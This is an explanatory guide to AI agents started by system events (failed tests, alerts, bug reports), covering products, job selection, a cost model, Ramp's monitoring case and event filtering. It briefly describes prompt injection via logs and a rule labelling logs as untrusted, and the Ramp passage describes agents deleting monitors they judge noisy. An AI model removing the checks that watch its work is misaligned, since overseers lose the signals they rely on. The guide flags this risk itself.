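# AI agents started by system events: how to build, limit and judge them

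## What an event-triggered agent is and how one run proceeds

An event-triggered agent is an AI agent that starts work in response to an event in a computer system, such as a failed test, an alert or a new bug report. Someone writes the agent's instructions in advance and attaches them to a type of event. The agent then carries them out each time such an event occurs, without anyone typing a request. Software teams use these agents for engineering operations, which means maintaining code, the systems that build and test it, and live services. Typical jobs are sorting new bug reports, investigating failed tests and gathering evidence about an outage.

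Cursor, Anthropic and GitHub all made event-triggered agents a standard product feature in the first half of 2026. Most public descriptions of these agents come from those companies, which are good sources on how their products work but less reliable on how well they work.

### The basic terms

An AI agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step, the model produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command line, a code editor or a search over logs. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which produces the next step. A run is one execution of the agent, from start to final output.

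An event is a recorded change in a system. Many relevant events occur in a repository, which stores a project's code and its history, often on a hosting service such as GitHub. Developers save changes as commits and keep unfinished work on a branch, a separate line of changes that doesn't affect the main version. When the work is ready, its author opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read, discuss, and accept or reject. New changes also trigger continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests the software. Once the software is live, monitors track it. A monitor is a rule that sends an alert when a measurement, such as the share of requests that fail, crosses a limit.

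A trigger is a rule that starts an agent when a particular event happens. The system where the event happens usually notifies the system that runs the agent through a webhook, a message that one program sends to another's web address as soon as something happens. Cursor's *Automations*, the guide to a feature of its AI coding tool, describes a webhook trigger as a private address where any program can start a run by sending a message with the right key.

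That key is an access token, a credential that lets a program read or change something within set permissions. The agent usually works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what its commands can reach.

### One run: a failed nightly test

Suppose a team's CI system runs the full test suite on the main branch at 2 a.m. every night, and one night a test of the invoicing code fails. The team has set up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to respond to such failures. This example uses Claude Code because Anthropic documents in detail how such runs work.

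The CI system records the failure, and that record is the event. The team's CI script has a filter that lets a run start only if the failure is on the main branch. Filters can also be on the agent's side. For pull requests, Anthropic lets users set conditions on the branch, labels or draft status, and a run starts only if every condition holds.

The script now sends a message to this task's own address, with an access token and the text of the failing log. The token can only start this task, so someone who stole it could trigger runs and send text but could not use it to read the code. Anthropic's servers reply with a link to the new session, which an engineer could open and watch.

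The session runs in a cloud sandbox and starts with a fresh copy of the repository. By default, it can reach only a list of common development sites, such as software package registries. Requests to other addresses fail with an error.

The model then receives two pieces of text, the standing instructions and the log. The standing instructions are the agent's written assignment and stay the same on every run. Here they might tell the agent to investigate the failure in the attached log, find the commit that caused it, open a draft pull request if the fix is small, and otherwise report its findings and stop. The log arrives inside a block that labels it as untrusted data and tells the model not to follow any instructions in it unless the standing instructions say otherwise. The label is needed because outsiders may have written some of the log, and a model can mistake their text for orders,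 a problem known as prompt injection. The label also has a side effect that a builder could easily miss. If the standing instructions never mention the attached text, the agent treats the log as background and does not act on it.

The agent then makes its tool calls. It reruns the failing test to see whether the failure repeats, reads the error, lists the commits since the last nightly run that passed and opens the files they touched. If it finds that someone changed how a function rounds prices, it edits the function, reruns the test and then runs the rest of the suite. Throughout, a separate classifier model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. After repeated blocks, the run stops and waits for someone to respond, which may take a long time at 2 a.m.

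The agent saves its edit on a new branch and opens a draft pull request, leaving the main version of the code unchanged. The branch's name begins with "claude/" unless the standing instructions direct otherwise. GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for writing agent tasks in Markdown (a plain-text format), more strictly separates proposing changes from making them. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, describes an agent with read-only permissions by default, a job that scans its proposed changes for threats, and another job that applies them. This arrangement is a staged write, and it depends on the configuration. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the protections do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs.

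In the morning an engineer reviews the pull request and accepts, amends or closes it. Anthropic's product lists the person who set up the task as the pull request's author. GitHub does the same for automations that use Copilot, its coding agent, and bars that person from approving the pull request, so a colleague has to review it. By default, GitHub also doesn't run CI on Copilot's pull requests until a person approves, because CI jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets. The delay seems to have annoyed some teams enough that GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting to skip this approval.

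The run leaves a log, a transcript of what the agent did. Anthropic's run history also gives each run an outcome, but "Succeeded" means only that the session ended without a reported failure, so the test may still be broken. A blocked network request, a missing tool or a half-finished repair shows up only in the transcript.

### Four ways of starting an agent

A person's prompt, a schedule, a program's call or an event could each start an agent on the same failed test. The four cases differ in who or what decides that the run should happen, but the work afterwards can be nearly identical.

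A person starts a prompted agent. For example, GitHub's *Fix with Copilot for failing Actions now in Pro, Pro+, and Max* (2026) describes a button on the log page of a failed CI job. When a subscriber clicks it, Copilot investigates the failure, adds a fix to the subscriber's branch and asks for a review.

A schedule starts an agent at set times. One example in GitHub's *About Copilot automations* is an agent that checks the main branch for failing tests every night, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request. The agent runs even when no tests have failed, so the team pays for some runs when there is nothing to fix.

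A program starts the agent by calling it at a point the program's author chose. One of Anthropic's examples is a release script that calls the agent after each new version goes live, so the agent can run quick checks and post a verdict to the team.

With an event trigger, the agent product receives events from another system and itself applies the rule for when to start an agent. For example, Cursor can start one when PagerDuty, a service that notifies engineers of incidents, records a new incident. According to Help Net Security's *Cursor Automations turns code review and ops into background tasks* (2026), the agent then reads logs and recent code changes, alerts the engineers on duty in Slack (a workplace chat service) and proposes a fix in a pull request.

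Calls and events differ mostly in how they are connected to the agent. The nightly run above began with a call from a CI script, but a failure prompted the call and no person asked for the run, so for the team's purposes it is event-triggered. The connection matters when a product's built-in trigger doesn't cover the event in question. Cursor's "workflow run completed" trigger, for example, matches only CI runs that began when someone uploaded new code, not scheduled ones. A team that relied on it would not be notified of nightly failures and might assume the tests had passed. A webhook call from the CI script would start the agent when a nightly test fails.

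Other cases are hard to classify because a person is partly involved. Cursor can start an agent on any new message in a connected Slack channel, so someone who tells colleagues that the checkout page is slow may set off a run without addressing the agent or even knowing that it exists. In June 2026 Cursor added a trigger that fires when someone reacts to a Slack message with a chosen emoji. GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026) describes a similar trigger, added that August, which starts the agent when a comment contains a set phrase. GitHub also puts a play button on each saved automation in its Copilot app. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* lists another mixed case, in which the system raises a security alert and a person assigns it to the agent.

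A workable test is whether a person decided that this particular run should happen. Someone makes that decision when they use the emoji, the set phrase, the play button or the assigned alert, so these are human-prompted uses even though the instructions may have existed for months. The run that follows the overheard Slack message is event-triggered because no one decided to start it. A company that counts its emoji-started runs as event-triggered credits the trigger with a judgment that an employee made.

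### From fixed-rule bots to a product feature

Programs that respond to changes without a request existed before language-model agents. Dependabot, a GitHub bot, opens pull requests that update the external software a project depends on. In the same pull request, it now also corrects the workflow lockfile, which records the exact version in use (GitHub, 2026). Because Dependabot follows fixed rules, it can propose a new version but cannot work out why that version breaks a test. A language model can attempt that, but its output is much harder to predict.

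In January 2025, *Introducing ambient agents* (Chase, 2025) gave a name to agents started by events. Written for LangChain, a company that sells tools for building agents, it defined ambient agents as agents that "listen to an event stream and act on it accordingly". Unlike chatbots, they can be triggered by more than human messages, and several can run at once. Chase objected that chat requires a person to open a window and write a message every time there is work to do, and allows only one conversation at a time. Chase wanted ambient agents to notify people, ask them questions and submit risky actions for review, rather than act with complete autonomy. The demonstration was an email assistant, not a tool for engineering operations. Chase also noted that many ambient agents run on a schedule and check for new events, which blurs the distinction between scheduled and event-triggered agents.

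The products followed about a year later. GitHub released a technical preview of Agentic Workflows in February 2026, and Cursor announced its version in *Automations* in March. Anthropic published *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) in April, and GitHub published *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* in June. Since then, there have been more ways to start a run.

| Product | Launch | What can start a run |
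|---|---|---|
| Cursor Automations | March 2026 | Schedules; webhooks; events from GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket, Slack, Linear, Sentry and PagerDuty |
| Anthropic's scheduled tasks | April 2026, as "routines" | Schedules; calls from other programs; GitHub events |
| GitHub's Copilot automations | June 2026 | Schedules; new issues; new or updated pull requests; comments, since August 2026 |

Anthropic's new name for the feature, "scheduled task", is unfortunate because a task can run on GitHub events alone. The feature is still a research preview. At launch, Anthropic promised one continuing session for each pull request, which would receive later comments and test failures. Now every event opens a separate session, so two updates to one pull request produce two independent runs. Cursor's agents can carry notes from one run to the next.

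GitHub sells two overlapping products, Copilot automations and Agentic Workflows. Copilot automations keep their settings outside the repository. Agentic Workflows turn a task written in ordinary language into a standard job for GitHub Actions, the company's CI service. When the public preview of Agentic Workflows opened in June, GitHub (2026) listed analyzing CI failures among the intended uses. General release followed on October 28, and Rojas reported in mid-November that GitHub had disclosed no adoption figures since the release. On the day of the release, GitHub (2026) also announced automations for whole projects in the Copilot app. Its example was a promotional video for every new feature, which is well outside engineering operations.

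### What the missing person used to do

The argument for these agents is that they reduce delay. Before a human-prompted agent can start, someone has to notice the problem, decide that it deserves attention and ask for help. At 2 a.m. none of that happens for hours, and for dull chores it may never happen. A trigger removes all three steps. GitHub invites developers to imagine opening a repository in the morning and finding the CI failures investigated, with fixes proposed. The Hans India's *Cursor launches ‘Automations’ to let AI coding agents run tasks independently* quotes a more modest claim that Jonas Nelle of Cursor made to TechCrunch, that people are still in the picture but "they aren't always initiating". Both companies have products to sell, but the point about delay is sound. It doesn't establish whether the fixes are any good.

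Starting an agent without a person's request also creates risk. A person who has just typed a request tends to read the reply and can stop an agent that has taken a wrong turn, but there may well be no one watching a triggered run. GitHub acknowledges "some additional risks" when no person initiates each task, and by default its Copilot automations ignore events from users who lack permission to change the repository. A mistake in the standing instructions also repeats with every matching event until somebody spots it. Triggers also remove a person's chance to decide that a task is unnecessary. An engineer who recognised last night's failure as the usual trouble with an unreliable test machine would never have asked for a fix to the invoicing code, but the trigger starts the agent anyway.

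## Deciding which jobs to give it

Before a team connects a trigger, it has to decide whether that kind of event is worth the agent's work. An engineer would otherwise decide this case by case. Some jobs suit a single decision made in advance, but others would produce a stream of results that nobody wanted, however capable the model.

The first question is whether ordinary code could do the job. *Continuous AI in practice*, GitHub's guide to running agents inside repositories, leaves anything with a clear rule, such as a misplaced bracket, to CI and gives agents the recurring chores that need judgment, such as checking whether the documentation still matches what the code does. GitHub sells both CI and agents, but the advice is sound because a fixed rule costs almost nothing to run and gives the same answer every time.

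### Five tests for a job

The job should recur, because someone has to write the instructions, connect the agent to its tools and correct both as the system changes, and that effort is worthwhile only over many runs. Alarm triage recurs often enough. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. The agent has completed thousands of runs and draws on 107 written playbooks, so what engineers learn from one alarm shortens the next investigation of the same kind. Moving from one database to another is a poor choice because the team does it only once, and the job would be over before the instructions were good.

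A machine signal should mark the start of the job, such as a new release going live. In *Run your daily engineering tasks in prod with agents*, Smith describes how an agent from Resolve AI, which sells agents for operating live services, handles a release. The agent starts at each deployment, reads what changed, and checks the service's health after five minutes and again after fifteen. Smith also lists neglected chores, including checking that the servers have enough capacity, a task nobody officially owns. No system event shows when that check is due, so a schedule suits it better.

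The event should contain most of the context the agent needs, or lead straight to it. *Stories from the Factory Floor* (Salem, 2026) describes agents at LaunchDarkly, a company that sells tools for controlling software releases. The agents handle recurring alerts from the monitoring service Datadog because they can get from the alert to the monitor's definition and the logs. They can't handle alerts from scheduled user interface tests, because those alerts contain little detail and the agents can't access the CI system, which holds the failing test, its trace and its screenshots. In these cases the agents correctly stop at "insufficient evidence", but the run is wasted.

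Better access would fix that case, but it won't help when nobody wrote the context down. Smith estimates that a deployment health check takes ten minutes to run, while learning which services to check and which thresholds to trust takes years. Resolve AI sells a product meant to supply that knowledge, so Smith has a reason to emphasize the difference.

Someone should be able to check the result easily. A repair to a failing test is fairly easy to check, since the reviewer can rerun the test and read a short change. A change meant to make a program faster is often hard to check, because the reviewer may have to measure it under realistic load to learn whether it helped. Merge rates fit this pattern. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that projects accepted 84.0% of agents' pull requests for routine chores and 82.1% of those for documentation, against 66.1% for new features and 55.4%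 for performance. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which covered 33,596 agent pull requests, also reports the lowest rate for performance, at 55%, with bug fixes at 64%. These rates are only a rough guide to how easy each kind of work is to check, since reviewers may approve documentation without checking it closely.

An easy check can also measure the wrong thing. In one GitHub experiment, an agent wrote more than 1,400 tests in 45 days and raised test coverage, the share of the code that tests execute, from about 5% to nearly 100%. Coverage is easy to check, but it doesn't measure whether the tests look for the right behavior. A person has to read the tests to find that out.

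Lastly, the team should be able to undo a wrong result. A diagnosis posted as a comment meets this requirement because an engineer can ignore it. Triage in general does well here, since 96.9% of the Kiro agent's tool calls only read data. A message telling customers their data is safe doesn't meet the requirement, because nobody can unsend it.

Developers seem to favor much the same limits. In *"What Should I Do?" Guidelines for Responsibly Integrating AI in Software Engineering*, Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) asked 860 Microsoft developers where they did and didn't want AI, and turned the answers into 35 guidelines. A year later, 258 developers at Microsoft, GitHub and Pfizer rated them. Among those who gave a yes or no, 97% wanted to adopt the guideline on automating routine, verifiable development work under human oversight, and 86% wanted to adopt the one that bars AI from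 changing live systems or access controls on its own. Only 8.3% of the Microsoft developers invited to the second survey replied, and the guidelines cover AI use in general, not just agents started by events. Still, teams that already run agents in CI have made similar choices. *GHAgentCI* (2026) examined 9,265 such workflows and classed 38.4% as review, 34.4% as triage and only 5.7% as writing the change itself.

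### Work that should wait for a person

Suppose a user opens an issue that says "search feels wrong". The fix might be a faster index, a different ranking of results or a clearer message when nothing matches, and nobody has decided which. A recurring event started the job and a pull request is easy to close, but the agent still has no goal. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. On a triggered run, there may be nobody to answer the agent's questions, so it either waits or guesses.

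Design decisions should also start with a person rather than a system event. For example, whether to split one service into two depends on what the team expects to build next year and who will maintain it. One of Choudhuri and colleagues' guidelines bars AI from settling architecture, business logic or unstated requirements, and 84% of those with an opinion wanted to adopt it. A few developers disagreed and would hand over more of these decisions.

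In other tasks, people work out what they want by seeing a result and changing the request. An engineer asks for a dashboard, sees the first version, realises they need different information and asks for that instead. Much of the value comes from those corrections. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changes beyond the request (51%). These are self-reports from volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. If nobody watches the run, such mistakes would probably be found only in the finished pull request.

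Stronger models will shrink this category less than one might expect. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a survey of the tools developers want, uses the term "bounded delegation" for a split in which AI takes on tedious, time-consuming work and people keep their craft and judgment. It treats the split as something developers choose regardless of what models can do. Also, when the goal is unclear, a better model can't look up a decision that nobody has made, though it can prepare for one. A trigger could reasonably start an agent that gathers the logs and similar complaints about search, and leaves the choice of fix to whoever reads them.

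No list of suitable jobs will satisfy a whole team, though. Wu and colleagues asked how much independence developers gave agents across 11 activities. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Two engineers may disagree about whether an agent should handle failed tests, and the one who will have to read its output ought to have a say before anyone connects the trigger.

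### The argument that a human start is the bottleneck

Companies that sell event-triggered agents argue that starting an agent by hand wastes most of what it could do. Sopala (2026) makes the sharpest case in *the best agent in your slack is the one nobody mentioned*, written for CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. If a person has to start every run, the agent can help only with problems that someone has noticed, put into words and found time to ask about. Sopala wants the agent to do the monitoring and legwork and people to decide what to do about the findings, so that they supervise after the run instead of before it.

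Resolve AI's *Always on agents for daily engineering tasks in production* also calls waiting for a human to decide there is work "the constraint worth removing". *Background Agents and the Self-Driving Codebase*, a vendor white paper, warns that without triggers the agents' value is "limited to the tasks someone thinks to trigger". It cites the event-driven agents of Ramp, a financial software company, as a model.

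They are right that attention is scarce. *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (2026), a catalogue of ways to arrange automated builds and releases, makes the same point about ordinary automation: a workflow that developers start by hand runs only when they remember and are available. But it also notes that every run uses computing resources, and that events can start runs faster than the runs finish.

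An engineer who starts an agent on one alert out of forty has also decided not to start it on the other thirty-nine, often for reasons that no log contains, such as a colleague restarting the server. Vendors overlook this judgment when they treat the start as a mechanical act, and Sopala compares the person to "a glorified start button". Resolve AI nearly concedes the point when it says the hard part of operational work is knowing what to do and why. Whether a slightly high reading matters depends on the hour, the load and what is normal for that system, and an agent that misjudges this "produces noise" until somebody turns it off.

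A trigger saves people the attention needed to choose events, but reading the results takes attention too. Whether it saves attention overall depends on the job. CodeRabbit charges for each minute its agent is active, so it also earns money on runs that nobody would have chosen.

An agent could in principle make the selection itself. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, propose that it should weigh the expected benefit of each possible message against how much it would disrupt the developer at that moment, and stay silent when no message is worth the disruption. They compared the public documentation of five coding agents, including Cursor's and Anthropic's triggered products and Jules, from their employer, Google. None of the documentation described calculating this disruption or treated silence as an explicit choice. A builder can tell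 an agent to report only what matters, but that instruction is fixed, and the agent doesn't learn from the reports people dismiss.

There is little direct evidence on how much it helps to have a person choose an agent's tasks. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from pull requests to the files that define servers and networks. Projects merged 78.9% of people's pull requests but 51.8% of those from automation bots, which work unprompted. For coding agents, the rate was 76.3% when the pull request disclosed the agent and 87.4% when it didn't. People probably started most of the agent runs, so their choice of tasks may explain some of the gap between agents and bots. It can't explain all of it, because bots do different work and a newer update often makes an older one pointless.

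Unprompted work can also do very well. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) studied nf-core, a community that maintains shared software for scientific data analysis. The community merged 98.46% of pull requests from Renovate, a bot that updates dependencies, and 96.93% of those from people. The rate was 72.13% for Dependabot and 51.94% for other bots. When nearly every event needs the same response, requiring a person to start the work only adds delay, because there is little for them to select.

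### A monthly balance

A team can put these considerations into one sum. The monthly value of an event-triggered agent, V, is

**V = N(aT − oR − c) − M − H**

- N is the number of events in the month.
- a is the share of events on which the agent produces a useful result.
- T is the labour that each useful result saves.
- o is the share of events on which the agent produces output that someone must read.
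- R is the cost of reading one output.
- c is the cost of one run.
- M is the monthly cost of upkeep.
- H is the expected harm, meaning the cost of each possible mistake multiplied by its chance of happening that month.

T should cover only work that people would have done. If nobody would have investigated a minor alert, a thorough investigation of it saves no labour, and the team should instead enter what it would have paid for the finding, which may be nothing.

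In an invented example, a team receives 400 alerts a month and its engineers cost $100 an hour. The agent produces something useful on a quarter of the alerts (a = 0.25), saving 30 minutes each time. It posts output on 40% of all alerts (o = 0.4), and each post takes 5 minutes to read. Each run costs $1, and upkeep takes 6 hours a month.

The 100 useful results save 50 hours, or $5,000. Reading 160 outputs takes 13.3 hours and costs $1,333. The runs cost $400 and upkeep $600. Before subtracting any harm, V is about $2,667 a month.

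If the agent posts on every alert, even when it finds nothing, it produces the same useful results, but the cost of reading its posts rises to $3,333 and V falls to about $667. If it goes back to posting on 40% of alerts but only a tenth of alerts yield a useful result, the saving drops to $2,000 and V is about −$333. At that posting rate, the agent breaks even when just under 12% of alerts yield a useful result. Before connecting the trigger, the team can run the agent on a sample of old alerts to estimate how often it will post and how often it will find something useful.

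The price of the model matters much less than the time people spend reading its output. GitHub's 1,400 tests cost about $80 in model usage, while an engineer who spent one minute on each would need more than 23 hours. The estimate of five minutes per output may also be too low. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption during a bug fix, and longer during design or security work. Adding ten minutes of recovery to each of the 160 outputs reduces V in the first case from $2,667 to zero. Collecting the less urgent results for one reading a day would avoid most of that loss. Duplicates also take up attention. Before Salem added a check for them at LaunchDarkly, an error that fired five times could lead to five near-identical pull requests, which raise o without adding anything useful.

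H is the hardest term to estimate and the one most easily left at zero. In the first case, one mistake a year that cost $32,000 would cancel the whole gain. H should also cover the 240 silent runs, because one of them may have dismissed a real outage. Some harms shouldn't be weighed against benefits at all. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) proposes a similar calculation, which counts interruption, faulty actions and lost privacy against the benefit, but it argues that no amount of expected benefit should offset a lack of authorization. An agent that isn't authorized to delete customer records shouldn't delete them, however large N is.

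### When the trigger beats a prompt

A positive V means the agent is better than no agent. The team could also let people start the same agent by hand, which is often closer in value to starting it by events. Someone would then have to scan the alerts to find the ones worth a run. Scanning 400 alerts a month at 2 minutes each would take 13.3 hours, or $1,333.

The following comparison of the two arrangements assumes that this person picks exactly the alerts on which the agent will be useful and reads every result, and that upkeep is the same $600. It leaves out harm and any value from a faster start.

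| Invented case | V with a trigger | V with a human start |
|---|---|---|
| Useful on 25% of alerts, triggered agent posts on 40% | $2,667 | $2,133 |
| Useful on 25%, triggered agent posts on every alert | $667 | $2,133 |
| Useful on 10%, triggered agent posts on 40% | −$333 | −$307 |

For the agent that posts on every alert, the trigger still makes money, but nearly $1,500 a month less than having a person start the agent. A team that looked only at V would keep the trigger.

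The trigger is worth using when the scanning and delay it avoids are worth more than the runs and reading it adds on events nobody would have chosen. In the first case, it avoids $1,333 of scanning and adds $800 in costs (300 runs at $1 and 60 useless outputs at $8.33 each), for a net saving of $533. If every alert produces output, the added cost is $2,800, and the trigger is worth using only if the faster start is worth more than about $1,467 a month. It could easily be worth that for an outage that stops customers from paying, but it won't be for labels on bug reports that nobody will open until Thursday.

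The comparison overstates how well a person would do, since in practice they would miss some of the useful alerts after the first hundred or so. It also overstates the trigger's benefit, because the trigger saves the 13.3 hours of scanning only if people stop scanning. Many on-call engineers will still read every alert as it arrives while the agent is new. The team then pays $800 a month for only a head start on the hundred alerts that mattered.

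## Choosing the trigger and filtering events

After choosing a job for the agent, a team has to decide whether a schedule, an event or a program call should start each run. The choice affects how long a problem goes unhandled, how many runs the team pays for and how much searching the agent has to do.

### Schedules, events and program calls

An agent that runs on a schedule finds a problem that can arise at any moment, on average, half an interval after it starts. In one example from Anthropic's *Set up routines*, a guide to giving Claude standing jobs in a team's chat channels, Claude checks the alert dashboard every two hours and posts about anything new, so it would find a fault after an hour on average and nearly two at worst. Products differ in how short the interval can be. Anthropic rejects schedules for its coding agent that run more than once an hour, while GitHub Agentic Workflows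 can run every five minutes, according to GitHub's *Triggers*. An event or a program call usually starts a run within seconds or minutes. Pan says in *Proactive Agents* that events can cut delay by 70–90% compared with regular checks, but the saving depends on the interval that the event replaces, so no general figure can be right.

Schedules have a predictable cost. A run every two hours comes to 360 runs in a 30-day month, whether or not anything has happened. One scheduled run can handle every event since the last run, while an event trigger starts a run for each event. If every run costs the same, the event trigger is cheaper only below 360 events a month. It costs almost nothing on quiet days, but its cost has no built-in limit, and one bad release could set off hundreds of runs in an hour.

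Events can also go missing. Anthropic limits how many GitHub events can start runs each hour and drops the rest. The next scheduled run would still find a problem whose event was dropped, if it checks the system's current state. For important jobs, it makes sense to use an event trigger for speed and a daily schedule to catch anything the trigger misses. Anthropic lets users attach both to one task.

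The trigger also affects how narrow the agent's task is. An agent started on a schedule has its standing instructions but no particular problem to work on. An agent started by an event gets one issue, pull request or alert. A program call can narrow the task further, because the calling program can do some of the work first. In the nightly test example, the CI script could send the failing log and a list of the commits since the last good run, though someone would then have to maintain that script.

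| | Schedule | Event | Program call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Half the interval on average | Usually seconds or minutes | Usually seconds or minutes after the call |
| Number of runs | Fixed by the interval | One per matching event | Set by the calling program |
| Where the agent starts | Everything the instructions cover | One issue, pull request or alert | Whatever the program sends |
| Main weakness | Empty runs and a broad task | Bursts and lost events | Extra code to maintain |

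Open-source projects seem to start agents from events more often than on schedules. For *Loop Engineering* (2026), Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues searched 36,487 repositories and confirmed that 217 had run agents without a person starting each run. Repository events started most of the runs in 180 of them, usually to review pull requests. Another 21 relied on schedules, and 15 used both. Schedules on a developer's own computer or inside an agent product leave no trace in a repository, so these figures probably undercount them.

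### The Ramp Sheets case

Ramp, the financial software company, tried triggering agents on a schedule and then by events in Ramp Sheets, its spreadsheet application with 10,000 users (*Our 10,000-user app has one AI monitor for every 75 lines*).

At first, Ramp started an agent every night to check the main features, stress-test recently merged pull requests and look for hidden bugs elsewhere. The agent worked in a sandbox with a running copy of the application, so it could make real requests and see the responses. When it found a real bug, it opened a pull request with a fix.

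The nightly agent found several real bugs a day. One was a timing error: the application reported that a task was complete a few seconds before the workbook was ready. More than once, an engineer released a feature with an unnoticed bug and the agent had proposed a fix by morning. But the agent kept reading the same files and running the same tests each night. It was good at finding bugs with wide effects but missed those that appeared only in unusual situations.

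Ramp already collected detailed logs and measurements in Datadog, but the agent struggled to tell which ones needed attention. Ramp concluded that no model available at the time could set priorities across a large live system. It named GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, and newer models have come out since, so a broad nightly brief might work better now.

In the second version, monitor alerts determined which problems an agent worked on. Whenever an engineer merged a pull request, an agent read the change and wrote monitors for the new code. The monitors were very specific, such as one that fired when the AI agent inside Ramp Sheets was working but the application wasn't sending its updates to users. When a monitor fired, Datadog sent a webhook that started another agent with the details of the alert. This agent reproduced the fault in its sandbox, pushed a fix and posted a message in Slack. An engineer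 still had to review the fix before merging it.

The new system found 40 real bugs in its first week, each minutes after a user ran into it. One user uploaded a spreadsheet with a type of embedded image that the code couldn't handle, and the agent had a fix ready moments later. When a Ramp employee reported a broken feature, the system had already flagged it.

Most of the alerts were false alarms, though. The agent had set poor limits on its monitors, so ordinary use of the application set many of them off. Monitors also fired repeatedly for the same fault and filled Slack with duplicate messages. Ramp added a triage step in which the agent decides whether the alert shows a real problem. If so, it pushes a fix and tells the team; otherwise, it adjusts or deletes the monitor. To stop duplicates, the agent links its pull request in the monitor's description, and later agents that find the link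 stop work. Within a few weeks, Ramp Sheets went from 10 monitors written by people to more than 1,000, or one for every 75 lines of code.

This is a before-and-after account by the company that built the system, with no control group. The second version gave the agent narrower tasks, started it sooner and watched far more of the code, so we can't tell which change helped most. The count of 40 may not be much of an improvement, because an agent that finds several bugs a day could find 20 or more in a week, and new monitors may catch a backlog of old faults in their first week. The gains in speed and detail are more convincing. Ramp doesn't say how many false alarms there were, how many fixes its engineers accepted or what the runs cost.

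Two parts of the design are risky to copy. First, an agent that deletes noisy monitors may delete a useful one, which then can't fire to reveal the mistake. For serious failures, Ramp advises keeping monitors that people wrote and trust. Second, the pull-request link appears only once there is a fix, so a monitor that fires again while the first agent is still working could start a second agent on the same fault. Catching duplicates before any agent starts would be safer.

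### What happens between the event and the run

Ordinary code can do that and several other checks. Some agent products include part of this code, but a team that connects its own webhook has to write it. The code is worth writing because triggers fire often. *GH-AWTrace* (2026), a dataset of GitHub Agentic Workflows, links 25,014 workflows to 4.1 million run records, an average of about 164 per workflow.

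The receiving program first checks who sent the message, because anyone who learned its web address could otherwise start runs. GitHub's *Best practices for using webhooks* recommends a secret that only the sender and receiver know. The sender uses it to calculate a signature from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. The receiver should then put the message in a queue and reply at once, because GitHub's self-hosted edition cancels a delivery after 30 seconds and an agent's run often takes longer.

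Next, the code discards events that have nothing to do with the job. It can check the event type, branch, labels and changed files without using a model. The filter needs to be quite exact. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* gives the example of a workflow that runs whenever someone opens or labels an issue, so opening an issue with two labels runs it three times. A filter can also check the project's state. GitHub Agentic Workflows can search the repository before a run and skip the run if, for example, yesterday's report is still open.

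A filter that is too strict can go unnoticed. Lulla and colleagues found a project whose triage workflow had run 6,290 times. In the version they examined, the workflow's search for issues to triage found none, and none of the runs they checked had reached the agent. The filter avoided the cost of the model, but anyone who looked only at the number of runs would have thought the agent was busy. On GitHub, skipping a workflow can also leave its check marked "Pending", which blocks the pull request from being merged if the project requires that check.

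For the events that remain, the code builds a key, a short label shared by all events that should lead to a single run. When a sender delivers the same message twice, the delivery's ID can serve as the key if the sender reuses that ID when it resends, as GitHub does. Separate events from a single fault have different IDs, so their key has to come from their contents, such as the name of the monitor and the affected service. The key should leave out the time and the machine's name, or every alert will look new. If the key is too broad, a second fault can look like a repeat of the first and get no investigation.

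The receiver has to look up and record the key in a single step. Otherwise, two copies that arrive together can both find no record and both start an agent. Pan also recommends saving the key and the result of the work in the same database transaction, so that a crash can't leave one without the other. That isn't possible when the result is a pull request on GitHub's servers. One workaround is to build the agent's branch name from the key, so a second attempt finds the branch that the first one made.

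Bursts of related alerts need grouping. Prometheus' *Alertmanager*, the guide to a widely used alert-handling tool, describes a network fault that cuts off half the copies of a service from their database. Each copy sends an alert, and the tool combines hundreds of them into one notification. It can also mute alerts that follow from a larger one, such as separate alerts for each service when a whole group of servers is unreachable.

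Even unrelated events can arrive faster than agents finish their work, so the team should cap the number of simultaneous runs. Pan describes an hourly job whose 9 a.m. run takes 90 minutes. The 10 a.m. run starts anyway, and the two agents independently change the same things. A lock that only one run can hold at a time prevents this. According to GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, GitHub Agentic Workflows run one agent job at a time for each AI engine and stop the agent after 20 minutes by default. Teams can also limit how many runs each user starts, though people with write access are exempt by default. None of these caps is a spending limit, since one long run can cost more than several short ones.

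When something fails, the code has to retry without repeating an action that already worked. *How I Debugged My Own Spam* (Bob, 2026), a post-mortem under the byline of an autonomous coding agent, describes a script that failed to do this. Every 30 minutes, the script checked whether a pull request already had a request for review by Greptile, an AI code reviewer, and posted one if it didn't. When GitHub's rate limit blocked the check, the script treated the failure as "no requests yet" and posted again, making more than 45 requests in six hours. The first fix made the script assume, after a failed check, that a request already existed. Four hours later there were more duplicates, because two sessions had checked the same pull request at almost the same moment, before either one's comment was visible. The agent then added a lock for each pull request.

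For review requests, the code should do nothing by default after a failed check. For an outage alert, it should pass the event to a person, because the outage could otherwise go unnoticed.

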